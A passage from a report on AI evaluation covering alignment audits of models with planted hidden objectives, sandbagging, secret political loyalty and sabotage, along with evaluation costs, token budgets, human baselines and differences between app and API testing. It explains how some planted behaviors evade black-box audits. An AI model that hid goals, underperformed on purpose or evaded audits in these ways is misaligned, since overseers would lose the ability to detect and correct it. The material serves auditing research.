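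These results don't contradict those of the game with four teams. The AuditBench agent did not get the model's training data, which may have been the most useful thing the successful teams had. The agent was also a small model, and a human expert might have made better use of the white-box tools.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) investigated why white-box tools help in some studies and not in others. The researchers suspected that many apparent gains came from drawing out what the model would have revealed anyway. To control for this, they trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had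 to predict its other decisions.

When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, tools based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and several other methods gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such tool can add:

gain in the best possible accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

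Here, I is the information the tool's output adds about the model's decision, beyond what the evaluator already has from the examples, the explanation and the new input. If a tool only repeats what the model would say when asked, I is zero and the tool can't improve on asking the model.

*Pando* suggests that black-box auditing works when the model's own words reveal the behavior, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) found similar evidence. The second study planted biases about race, gender and age in models that make clinical decisions. The auditing agent found racial bias most often and age bias least often. Its success with black-box tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

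A single ranking of access levels is therefore unlikely to hold for every audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) similarly concludes that deeper access matters for some audit tasks, but that in others an evaluator who sees only outputs may do as well with enough data and computing.

### Knowing what to look for

Evaluators with identical access can also differ in what they know. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only with users who already held certain extreme views. The behavior appeared in about 70% of suitable test conversations. The auditors had black-box access at each of five levels of prior knowledge.

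At the three lowest levels, five standard techniques failed to detect the behavior in any model, even at the third level, where the auditor knew what kind of situation triggered it but not whom it favored. Each technique produced 30 replies per model at each level, for a total of 3,150. These replies came from a small set of handwritten prompts, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique.

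At the highest level, the auditor had nearly all the information, and false alarms became a problem. Automated audits elicited the behavior in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main trained models, but they also produced similar-looking replies in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before this training. The best results came from outside-the-box access. A model that read samples of the training data could identify the harmful examples, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data.

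### Skill with the same access

AuditBench provides the clearest comparison of skill. Its simple and improved black-box tools gave the agent the same kind of access and differed only in the quality of the prompts. One tool has the model being tested continue a plain text outside the chat format. The agent succeeded in about 35% of attempts with the simple version, where it wrote the prompts itself, and in 58% with the improved version, where a second model wrote them. In two thirds of the attempts where the simple version was available, the agent never used it.

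These figures measure success at finding a behavior. Measuring how capable a model is also takes skill, because evaluators have to get the model to show the most it can do, a process called elicitation. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tests elicitation methods on models trained to perform badly unless the input contains a password. Researchers try to recover a model's full performance without using the password. Since they know how well the model performs with it, they can measure how much of that performance each method recovers.

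Taylor and colleagues locked their sandbagging models this way. Better prompting raised one model's score on a set of security exercises by 8 percentage points, but prompting was unreliable in general. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both models. This result is stronger for elicitation than for detection, because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too. An evaluator who sees a score rise can't tell whether the model was hiding the ability or just learned it. Some of the gain depends on access as well as skill, since a customer who can only send prompts can't use this method.

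A test score is a lower limit on what a model can do. If an evaluator fails to draw out the model's full ability, the score will be too low, and a dangerous model may appear to be below the threshold for extra safeguards. The error can be large on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If a better prompt or tool raises the same model's success rate per step to 97%, it will finish the task 54% of the time.

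As with the targeted searches that Kaur describes, a clean result is weaker evidence when the auditor is less able to find flaws. If there were no false alarms, a clean report at AuditBench's 35.5% success rate for chat alone would lower the odds that a model is flawed by about a third. At a 58% success rate, it would lower them by more than half. On the hardest group of models, where the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, it would lower them by less than a quarter. Every AuditBench model has a planted behavior, so the benchmark doesn't provide a false alarm rate. Any false alarms would make these reductions smaller.

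### Automating the auditor

If skilled evaluators are scarce, AI might do some of their work. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three agents built to do this. One reason Anthropic gave for building them was that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful auditing games is "near-impossible".

The first, an investigator, played the hidden-objective game with chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data. It won 13% of the time, partly limited by weaknesses such as fixating on early hypotheses. Running many copies and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Human teams with comparable access had won all three of their games, though they had days to work. Anthropic had also used the same game to develop the agent, so the agent's win rates may be too favorable.

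The second agent builds a test for a behavior that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations to look for any worrying behavior. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged. The agents used models from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

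Anthropic has since released two tools that outsiders can use. One is *Petri*, released in October 2025. A researcher writes short instructions describing a situation to explore, one model acts as the auditor, simulating users and tools over many turns, and another scores the transcripts. In its first trial, on 14 frontier models with 111 instructions, Petri brought out deception, cooperation with misuse and other problems. Anthropic says researchers can use it to test an idea about a model's behavior with only minutes of hands-on work, and the company has used it in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

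Petri is used to explore a model's behavior, while *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for measuring one behavior that the researcher chooses. The tool generates scenarios that might provoke the behavior and estimates how often and how severely it occurs. Its scores correlated strongly with the researchers' ratings. New scenarios are useful because fixed tests take a long time to build and can become obsolete when they leak into the training data of later models. But the scenarios are invented, so Bloom's rates don't estimate how often a behavior occurs in real use.

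Later tests of Petri had mixed results. In AuditBench, an agent given Petri's summaries found models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone. But for models that withheld information to protect animals, the summaries reduced the number of successful attempts from 60 to 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and many pursued ideas suggested by Petri's default instructions, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Lamerton and Roger gave Petri instructions suited to each level of knowledge, but it still couldn't reliably distinguish their trained models from ordinary ones at the three lowest levels.

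In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's release process on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A human working with an auditing agent caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so this test was easier than the hidden-objective game.

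Automation saves the most labor in running and scoring conversations. A person still has to choose what to look for and decide which findings are real, and inexperienced evaluators are likely to find those the hardest parts. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or researchers it supports, although the AuditBench results are not favorable to the company's own tools.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

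It isn't clear whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think their planted flaws may be easier to find, because narrow training tends to change a small, recognizable part of a model. Taylor and colleagues think the sandbagging in their models may be harder to detect than accidental sandbagging, because the red team deliberately trained it in, as a malicious developer might. They also suspect that password-locked abilities are easier to restore than abilities a model hides for its own reasons.

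The way researchers plant a behavior can matter more than the auditor's tools. AuditBench used the same 14 behaviors with each type of training, and the average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the type that was easiest to audit and 22.2% for the hardest. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviors will also help with natural ones.

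The models are also far from the current frontier. *Pando* used a model with 2 billion parameters, Lamerton and Roger's largest had 32 billion, and AuditBench's main results come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The human games have small samples as well. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, which they say is too few to estimate a detection rate.

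Auditing agents have also found natural behaviors. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found that Claude Opus 4 tended to drift toward "spiritual bliss" in some long conversations. But nobody had a list of the model's real flaws, so nobody could calculate what share the agent had missed.

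## Cost records: computing and expert labour

The computing bill for testing AI agents is roughly the product of five numbers:

cost = tasks × repeats × models × scaffolds × price per rollout

A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, often many steps long. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop of steps to follow. The price of a rollout depends mainly on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model reads and writes and what the developer charges for each, though rented machines and grading can add to it. The numbers in the formula are multiplied together, so a modest increase in each one produces a very large bill. The formula leaves out the cost of the people who write the tasks, run the tests and provide a standard of comparison.

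### What published evaluations cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service, has one of the most detailed public accounts of evaluation costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per rollout. The average rollout used about 115,000 tokens.

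Costs vary widely around that average. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. The choice of scaffold also affects cost. On one set of web tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, while GPT-5 with another scaffold cost $171 and succeeded 42% of the time.

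Those two figures come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs on the website of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. The table gives some of the survey's other figures, each for a single run of one model or agent through the benchmark.

| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | 42 sets of questions and other short tasks | $85–$10,926 |
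| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19–$77 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web research and reasoning | $7.80–$2,829 |
| RE-Bench | 7 research engineering problems, 8 hours each | $140–$840 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine learning competitions, 24 hours each | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to reproduce | About $9,500 |

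Stanford's HELM shows that evaluation was already expensive before agents. The range in the table covers models tested through paid APIs. Testing an open model took 540 to 4,200 hours on GPUs, the processors that run AI models. Testing all 30 models cost roughly $100,000.

The formula is easiest to apply to PaperBench. Developers use tests like it to judge whether AI could speed up AI research, which several of them treat as a potential danger. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) puts the API fees for one 12-hour rollout with OpenAI's o1 model at $400, and automated grading at $66. One attempt at each of 20 papers, with one model and one scaffold, therefore costs 20 × $466 = $9,320, plus a few hundred dollars to rent GPUs. The team attempted each paper three times, which at these prices costs about $28,000 per model. The OpenAI team also had to drop Claude 3.7 Sonnet because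 Anthropic's API restricted how many requests it could send.

API fees alone can understate the cost of an evaluation. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, reports more than 470,000 rollouts for just over $120,000 in API fees, or about 26 cents each. But the work also ran for 50 days on up to 64 high-end GPUs. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the rate Hugging Face uses, running all 64 for the full 50 days would have added about $190,000.

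None of these figures includes the cost of mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues paid for one set of rollouts, then found that the scaffold had leaked test data to the agent, so they had to discard the results. They also say that before they built shared software for the task, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week.

### The price of finding a rare failure

It takes 30,000 tests to be 95% sure of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tests. For one model with one scaffold, they would cost about $55,000 at HAL's average of $1.84 per test, or $14 million at PaperBench's $466. Measuring the failure rate to within about 10% takes a million tests, which would cost $1.84 million at HAL's average.

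HAL measures how well agents do their tasks, so its average cost is only a rough guide to the price of a safety test. Conversations can be much cheaper, but long ones can become expensive because an API charges for the whole conversation again at every turn. If each user message has 50 tokens and each reply has 300 (invented figures), the model reads 67,500 tokens and writes 6,000 over 20 turns. At September 2025 prices, without any discount for repeated text, the conversation would cost $1.46 with Claude Opus 4.1 and less than a cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash. For 30,000 such conversations, the bills would be about $44,000 and $275.

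Hugging Face argues that a lack of money now limits academics, journalists and government institutes before a lack of technical ability does. It offers no survey to support this, and the claim fits some of these groups better than others. According to the article, one GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly pays for tests much longer than HAL's.

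### Repeats

Repeating each task makes a score less noisy, but the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of repeats. If an agent has an even chance on each of 50 tasks, its score from a single run has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Running every task eight times reduces this to 2.5 points but costs eight times as much. Hugging Face calculates that eight repeats would raise the cost of HAL from $40,000 to about $320,000. A PaperBench evaluation of one agent would cost more than $75,000.

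Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is. On τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, a success rate of 60% on single attempts can drop to 25% when the agent must succeed on all eight attempts at a task. If all the tasks were equally hard, the 25% would be below 2% (0.6⁸). The agent must therefore be reliable on some tasks and erratic on others, which can't be seen from the 60% score alone.

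Because of these costs, evaluators often leave some models untested on some benchmarks. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), HAL had grown to 29,923 rollouts with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but only nine models had results on every benchmark. The paper attributes such gaps to the expense of testing agents.

### How token budgets change the result

Evaluators usually limit the tokens, steps or time an agent can use on a task, and a low limit can make a capable model look weak. AISI and the security company Irregular tested this on private sets of hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

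Each rollout at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but running many of them is expensive. A later AISI study gave ten models five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, which would cost about $35,500 at $10 per attempt.

Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains also become expensive quickly. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On that trend, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

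AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, expresses the effect of the token budget as a time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. On short hacking tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the horizon also grew about 60% faster at the larger budget. Testing with a small budget therefore understates both how dangerous models are and how quickly that danger is growing.

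Low token limits distort the results of long tasks most, because the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would need. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. No model with a limit below 30 million tokens completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

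Larger token budgets don't always raise scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks and let them submit more than one answer. The table shows how much scores increased when the budget rose from the top of the usual published range to the larger limit.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
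|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure is based on only 12 problems. The two gains on computer and software tasks are small partly because the usual budgets there were already large. AISI's July article reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks, but it starts from 1 million tokens.

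On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual computing budget, even though that budget is tiny. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code, and little when they get weak feedback or none. If so, an evaluator with little money could test how a chatbot answers medical questions without paying for long rollouts, but could not test hacking that way. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a different scaffold might still bring out more ability on HealthBench.

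Letting models submit more than one answer also raised their scores on all five benchmarks, by between 6 and 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the software showed the model whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not. Two evaluators with the same budget can therefore report quite different abilities for the same model.

One way to choose a token limit for each attempt is to calculate the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the limit is so low that almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the limit where the cost per success is lowest. That shows what an attacker on a budget would pay, but not the most a well-funded attacker could do.

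### Paying people for a baseline

A model's score is easier to interpret when evaluators have a human baseline, a measure of how people perform on the same tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used more than 800 of these baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. Most of the hours went into two sets of tasks developed by METR, the nonprofit where they worked. HCAST contains software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench contains the seven eight-hour research engineering problems in the table above.

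METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and recorded their screens to prevent cheating. It offered bonuses for completing a task and for doing so faster than others. About 460 attempts at HCAST tasks yielded only 286 usable successes. The bonuses may have contributed to this low number, because people could earn more by abandoning a hard task for one that suited them. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the completion time.

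The human baseline also depends on whom the evaluator hires. METR asked outside contractors to fix a few problems in its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model that matches the contractors' speed may still be far slower than the maintainers.

Kwa and colleagues report how many hours their human baselines took, but not what the people were paid. They estimate that running the models took the equivalent of 50,000 hours on an H100, a powerful GPU, which would cost $125,000 at $2.50 an hour. If the baselines cost more than about $50 an hour, human labour cost more than running the models. RE-Bench shows the same imbalance. One pass by an agent takes 56 to 336 hours of H100 time, or $140 to $840 at the same rate, but the human baseline took 71 expert attempts. At eight hours each, that would be 568 hours of skilled work.

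Other studies publish their rates. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can do biology tasks with potential for misuse, paid qualified biologists $200 for each task they finished. They had up to five hours per task, so the pay for a finished task was at least $40 an hour. *CentaurEval* (2025), a study of people programming with AI, paid 45 participants about $40 each, or $1,800 in total.

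Evaluations that use more senior experts take more time as well as more money. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in AI research, recruited 24 people who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before they saw the task. For PaperBench, eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers, and the best attempts continued for up to four weeks of part-time work. Writing the grading criteria took several weeks per paper, with help from the original researchers. Starace and colleagues found it hard to train anyone else to write the criteria well.

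Baselines become more expensive as models improve, because evaluators need longer tasks to challenge the models. Three successful baselines for a one-hour task might take three or four hours of work. For a 40-hour task, they would take 120 hours if every attempt succeeded and about 240 if half failed. METR's contractors often failed more than half the time on its longer tasks.

### A laboratory trial with novices

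Some risks have to be tested with human participants. To find out whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to put untrained people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 volunteers, most of them undergraduates. The research group Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

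The participants had to complete five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and were trained only in safety and the use of AI. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

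According to a post by one of the researchers who ran it (METR, 2026), the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. That is in line with the cost of producing leading sets of biology questions, which the post puts at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The researcher argues that the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of talented people, especially people who can organize them. This may be true for institutions that can raise $2 million, but a university group that can't would still be limited by cost.

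Even at this price, the trial could not answer its main question precisely, because only nine people completed the core tasks. A standard calculation suggests that the trial would have needed about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate.

Time is also a problem, because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and they released four new frontier models while the trial was running. In its post, METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using the results to check whether cheaper tests are reliable. METR acknowledges that this makes sense only if the developer can tighten its safeguards after release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports in *Latest from the FMF* that it has joined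 the nonprofit Sentinel Bio in funding a large study of this type.

### Shorter tests

Evaluators can save a great deal of computing on fixed sets of questions by asking fewer of them. Hugging Face describes an analysis of HELM in which 100 to 200 times less computing gave nearly the same ranking of models. Another project cut a 14,000-question exam to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. This is possible because a small share of the questions accounts for most of the differences between models, and researchers can identify those questions from earlier results.

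Agent benchmarks can be shrunk much less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents completed, which cuts the number of tasks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 without changing the ranking much. These benchmarks often start with only 50 or 100 tasks, so evaluators have less to cut, and each remaining task is still a long rollout with an uncertain result. Evaluators also have fewer past results to learn from, with 13 to 38 agents and only two scaffolds per HAL benchmark. Even with the largest reduction, HAL with eight repeats would cost about $91,000, more than twice the original cost.

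A cheaper version of a test may measure something different from the original. OpenAI made a version of PaperBench that grades the agent's code without running it, which roughly halves the cost of the rollouts and cuts the cost of grading from $66 to $10 per paper. But o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, and Starace and colleagues recommend the cheaper version just as a rough first indication.

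A short test that preserves a ranking may be useless for finding rare failures. Suppose a model fails 1 time in 10,000. A set of 14,000 independent questions has about a 75% chance of catching at least one failure, while a set of 100 has a 1% chance. The ranking would hardly change, because such a rare failure barely affects the average score. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty can make this worse, because it removes the tasks that nearly every agent passes, and an unexpected failure on one of those may be what a safety evaluator is looking for.

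Evaluators can also stop a test early once the answer is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces free software that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or has settled. On public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned trials by 57% to 97% without changing the scores much. The reduction would be smaller for an evaluator who had planned fewer trials.

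Rare events are again hard to measure. By the rule of three, 300 attempts without a failure put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, but they don't distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts from one that fails once in a million. AISI recognizes this problem, and its software requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

### Shared results and free access

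Different groups often pay for the same test. Hugging Face gives the example of a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist who each run similar models through similar benchmarks and publish only a final score. It recommends Every Eval Ever, a project that converts results from several testing programs into a common format so that others can reuse them. Hugging Face hosts the project's data, so it isn't neutral, but HAL provides some independent support for reusing results. Kapoor and colleagues published all of HAL's agent logs, and both *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyzed HAL data without paying to run the agents again. The first paper puts the cost of the 242 agent runs it used at about $46,000.

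Sharing works less well for dangerous abilities. AISI and Irregular keep their hacking tasks private, and detailed results from biology tests could help people who intend harm. Public answers also spoil a test. Kapoor and colleagues found agents looking up the benchmark online instead of solving the task. Evaluators also cannot always be sure that two results describe the same model. Some providers change the model behind an API name without notice. Services such as OpenRouter, which Peart and colleagues used for their crisis test, may run versions of a model at different numerical precision under the same name.

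Research credits and free accounts reduce what the evaluator pays, but someone else pays the difference. In *CentaurEval*, 11 of the 45 participants used free educational accounts for an AI programming tool, while the other 34 accounts cost a total of $480. Credits save much more in large automated tests, but they don't pay for experts or remove limits on how many requests an evaluator can send. When the credits come from the developer of the model under test, the evaluator also depends on that developer's support to continue testing.

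### Falling prices

Falling prices might make computing costs a temporary problem. Cottier (2025) estimates in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. For example, PaperBench's automated grader cost $830 per paper with o1 and scored 0.84 on a measure of accuracy. With o3-mini, released about six weeks later, it cost $66 and scored 0.83.

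The falling cost of a given level of performance helps evaluators when they repeat an old test or need a model to simulate users and grade replies. It helps much less when they test the newest models, because they want to know the most a new model can do. That requires harder tasks, longer rollouts and paying whatever the developer charges for its best model. METR, in a 2026 note on ways to measure ability, distinguishes the cost of reaching a given score from the score that a given budget can buy. It quotes research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that "achieving frontier performance continues to demand higher frontier expenditure" even as older abilities become cheap. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets is consistent with this.

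Cottier thinks a thorough and timely evaluation of frontier models might cost millions of dollars a year. Waiting would be cheaper, but misusing the model would also become cheaper, so an evaluator who waits may discover a dangerous ability only when many other people can afford to use it. If a successful attack costs $1,000 in computing when a model comes out, a year later it would cost about $110 at the slow end of Cottier's range for falling prices and about $1 at the fast end.

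## Observation from outside: testing deployed assistants without the developer's help

Anyone with an account can send messages to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and save the replies. A failure found this way is strong evidence because it happened in the product people use. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that researchers need no special access to run adversarial tests on public systems. But researchers often need the developer's cooperation to show that a system is trustworthy.

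The main drawback of testing through an ordinary account is that it is slow, which is why most evaluators use the API. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, research assistants at Princeton copied every message between a simulated user and ChatGPT by hand, a total of 560 turns across 28 conversations. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) automated the browser instead, but sent no more than 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the services or triggering their bot defenses. At that pace, the 30,000 tests needed to catch a 1-in-10,000 failure would take 25 days with single-message tests and 500 days with 20-turn conversations.

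### What the API leaves out

| Part of the product | What it does in the app | What a tester can do through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Precede every conversation | Add a publicly circulated copy, which may be incomplete or out of date |
| Memory | Brings details from earlier conversations into new ones | Paste in an invented history |
| Tools | Search the web or read a user's connected records | Switch on the API's own search tool |
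| Filters | Block or change some messages and replies | Add a substitute filter, without knowing how the real one works |
| Routing | Passes some conversations to a different model | Choose one model by name |

Routing matters particularly for safety tests because ChatGPT can move especially sensitive conversations to a model that reasons for longer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* points out that nobody outside OpenAI can test this at scale.

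Some features also depend on who the user is. Health in ChatGPT, a feature that can draw on medical records, became widely available in the United States in July 2026. When Pu, Chang and colleagues (*Challenges of Auditing*, 2026) selected it for 50 patients' questions, it activated for only 42, because the other eight were about someone else's health. Developers don't sell access in every country, and researchers in China, Russia and Iran cannot use OpenAI's API directly. OpenAI's services agreement for businesses bars customers from letting minors use its services without a parent's consent, which makes it harder to study how an assistant treats teenagers.

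### Direct comparisons

Wang and colleagues sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the app and the API, within seconds of each other, and graded all the replies the same way. They asked each question five times, with memory switched off and web search also off where possible. The questions came from nine benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

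Average scores were 3.4 percentage points lower in the apps, and all seven systems did worse there. Gaps on individual benchmarks were larger, typically 6.5 points across five of the systems, but they partly canceled out in the average because some benchmarks favored the app. The largest gap was on a sycophancy test that describes a personal dispute twice, with right and wrong reversed the second time, and counts how often the model sides with the writer in both versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28 percentage points more often in the app.

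The order of the systems changed too. Rankings from the API and the apps had an average correlation of only 0.52, and they agreed least where the scores were close.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app. Adding the circulated system prompts made the API's replies vary between runs about as much as the app's, but reduced the typical gap in scores only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings that control randomness had no significant effect, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of the cases they tried. Outsiders cannot confirm that an app and an API run the same model, so part of the gap may come from different models rather than the layers around them. The ChatGPT accounts were also on an Enterprise plan, which may differ from consumer plans.

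Other studies disagree about whether models look safer through the API or through the app or website. In the Princeton conversations, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the app, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app. With GPT-5, the app did slightly worse. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scores how far models endorse a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 22 points higher through the API, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 21 points higher on the web. On personality questionnaires, the seven models in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave less hostile answers through the API.

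The gap between the app and the API also depends on what the evaluator measures. Pu and colleagues put their 50 questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 three times through each route. GPT-5.4 stated a limit on what it could do, with words such as "I can't", in 42% of API replies but only 25% of app replies. App replies asked users for more information than API replies with GPT-5.3, but for less with GPT-5.4. The medical content differed much less between routes. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap in the conditions, tests and referrals that GPT-5.3 mentioned was 0.62 between the app and the API, compared with 0.65 between repeats through the same route.

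An API test may therefore be a fair guide to the medical content of ChatGPT's replies, at least for a new user who asks a single question. Pu and colleagues tested without memory, connected records or earlier messages, and these may affect replies more than whether the test uses the API or ChatGPT itself. They cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health answers to a user's religion and did not recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lungs. An outsider cannot recreate that conversation through the API.

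The gap between API and app results changes direction with the model, the version and the behavior, so evaluators can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Running the full test through the API and repeating a sample by hand in the app would take less work than testing everything in the app, and would at least reveal a large discrepancy. Pu and colleagues want regulators to make developers offer researchers an API that reproduces the consumer product.

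### Systems that change without notice

Even a good test of an app describes it only at the time of the test. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of this problem, compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that those were openly different versions. The comparison could show that updates change behavior, but not that a model changes while its name stays the same.

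*LLM Spirals of Delusion* illustrates the second problem. In August 2025, GPT-5's chat model showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior in simulated conversations about delusions and conspiracies. In October, a model with the same API name showed roughly the reverse. Users had some warning that the model might change, because it was named "gpt-5-chat-latest", but they couldn't tell from the name when or how it had changed.

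An assistant can also change while its model stays the same. In three incidents in 2025, Grok ran on the social network X with altered system prompts. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third.

### Testing which model a service runs

Companies that host other developers' models may alter them to save money, or add a hidden watermark to the text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a method for detecting such changes from outputs alone.

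The tester needs a trusted copy of the model. In the standard version of the test, the copy and the service each continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, ten times per fragment on average. The similarity of two replies to the same fragment is the number of positions where they have the same character. The tester then calculates

distance = (average similarity within the copy's replies) + (average similarity within the service's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).

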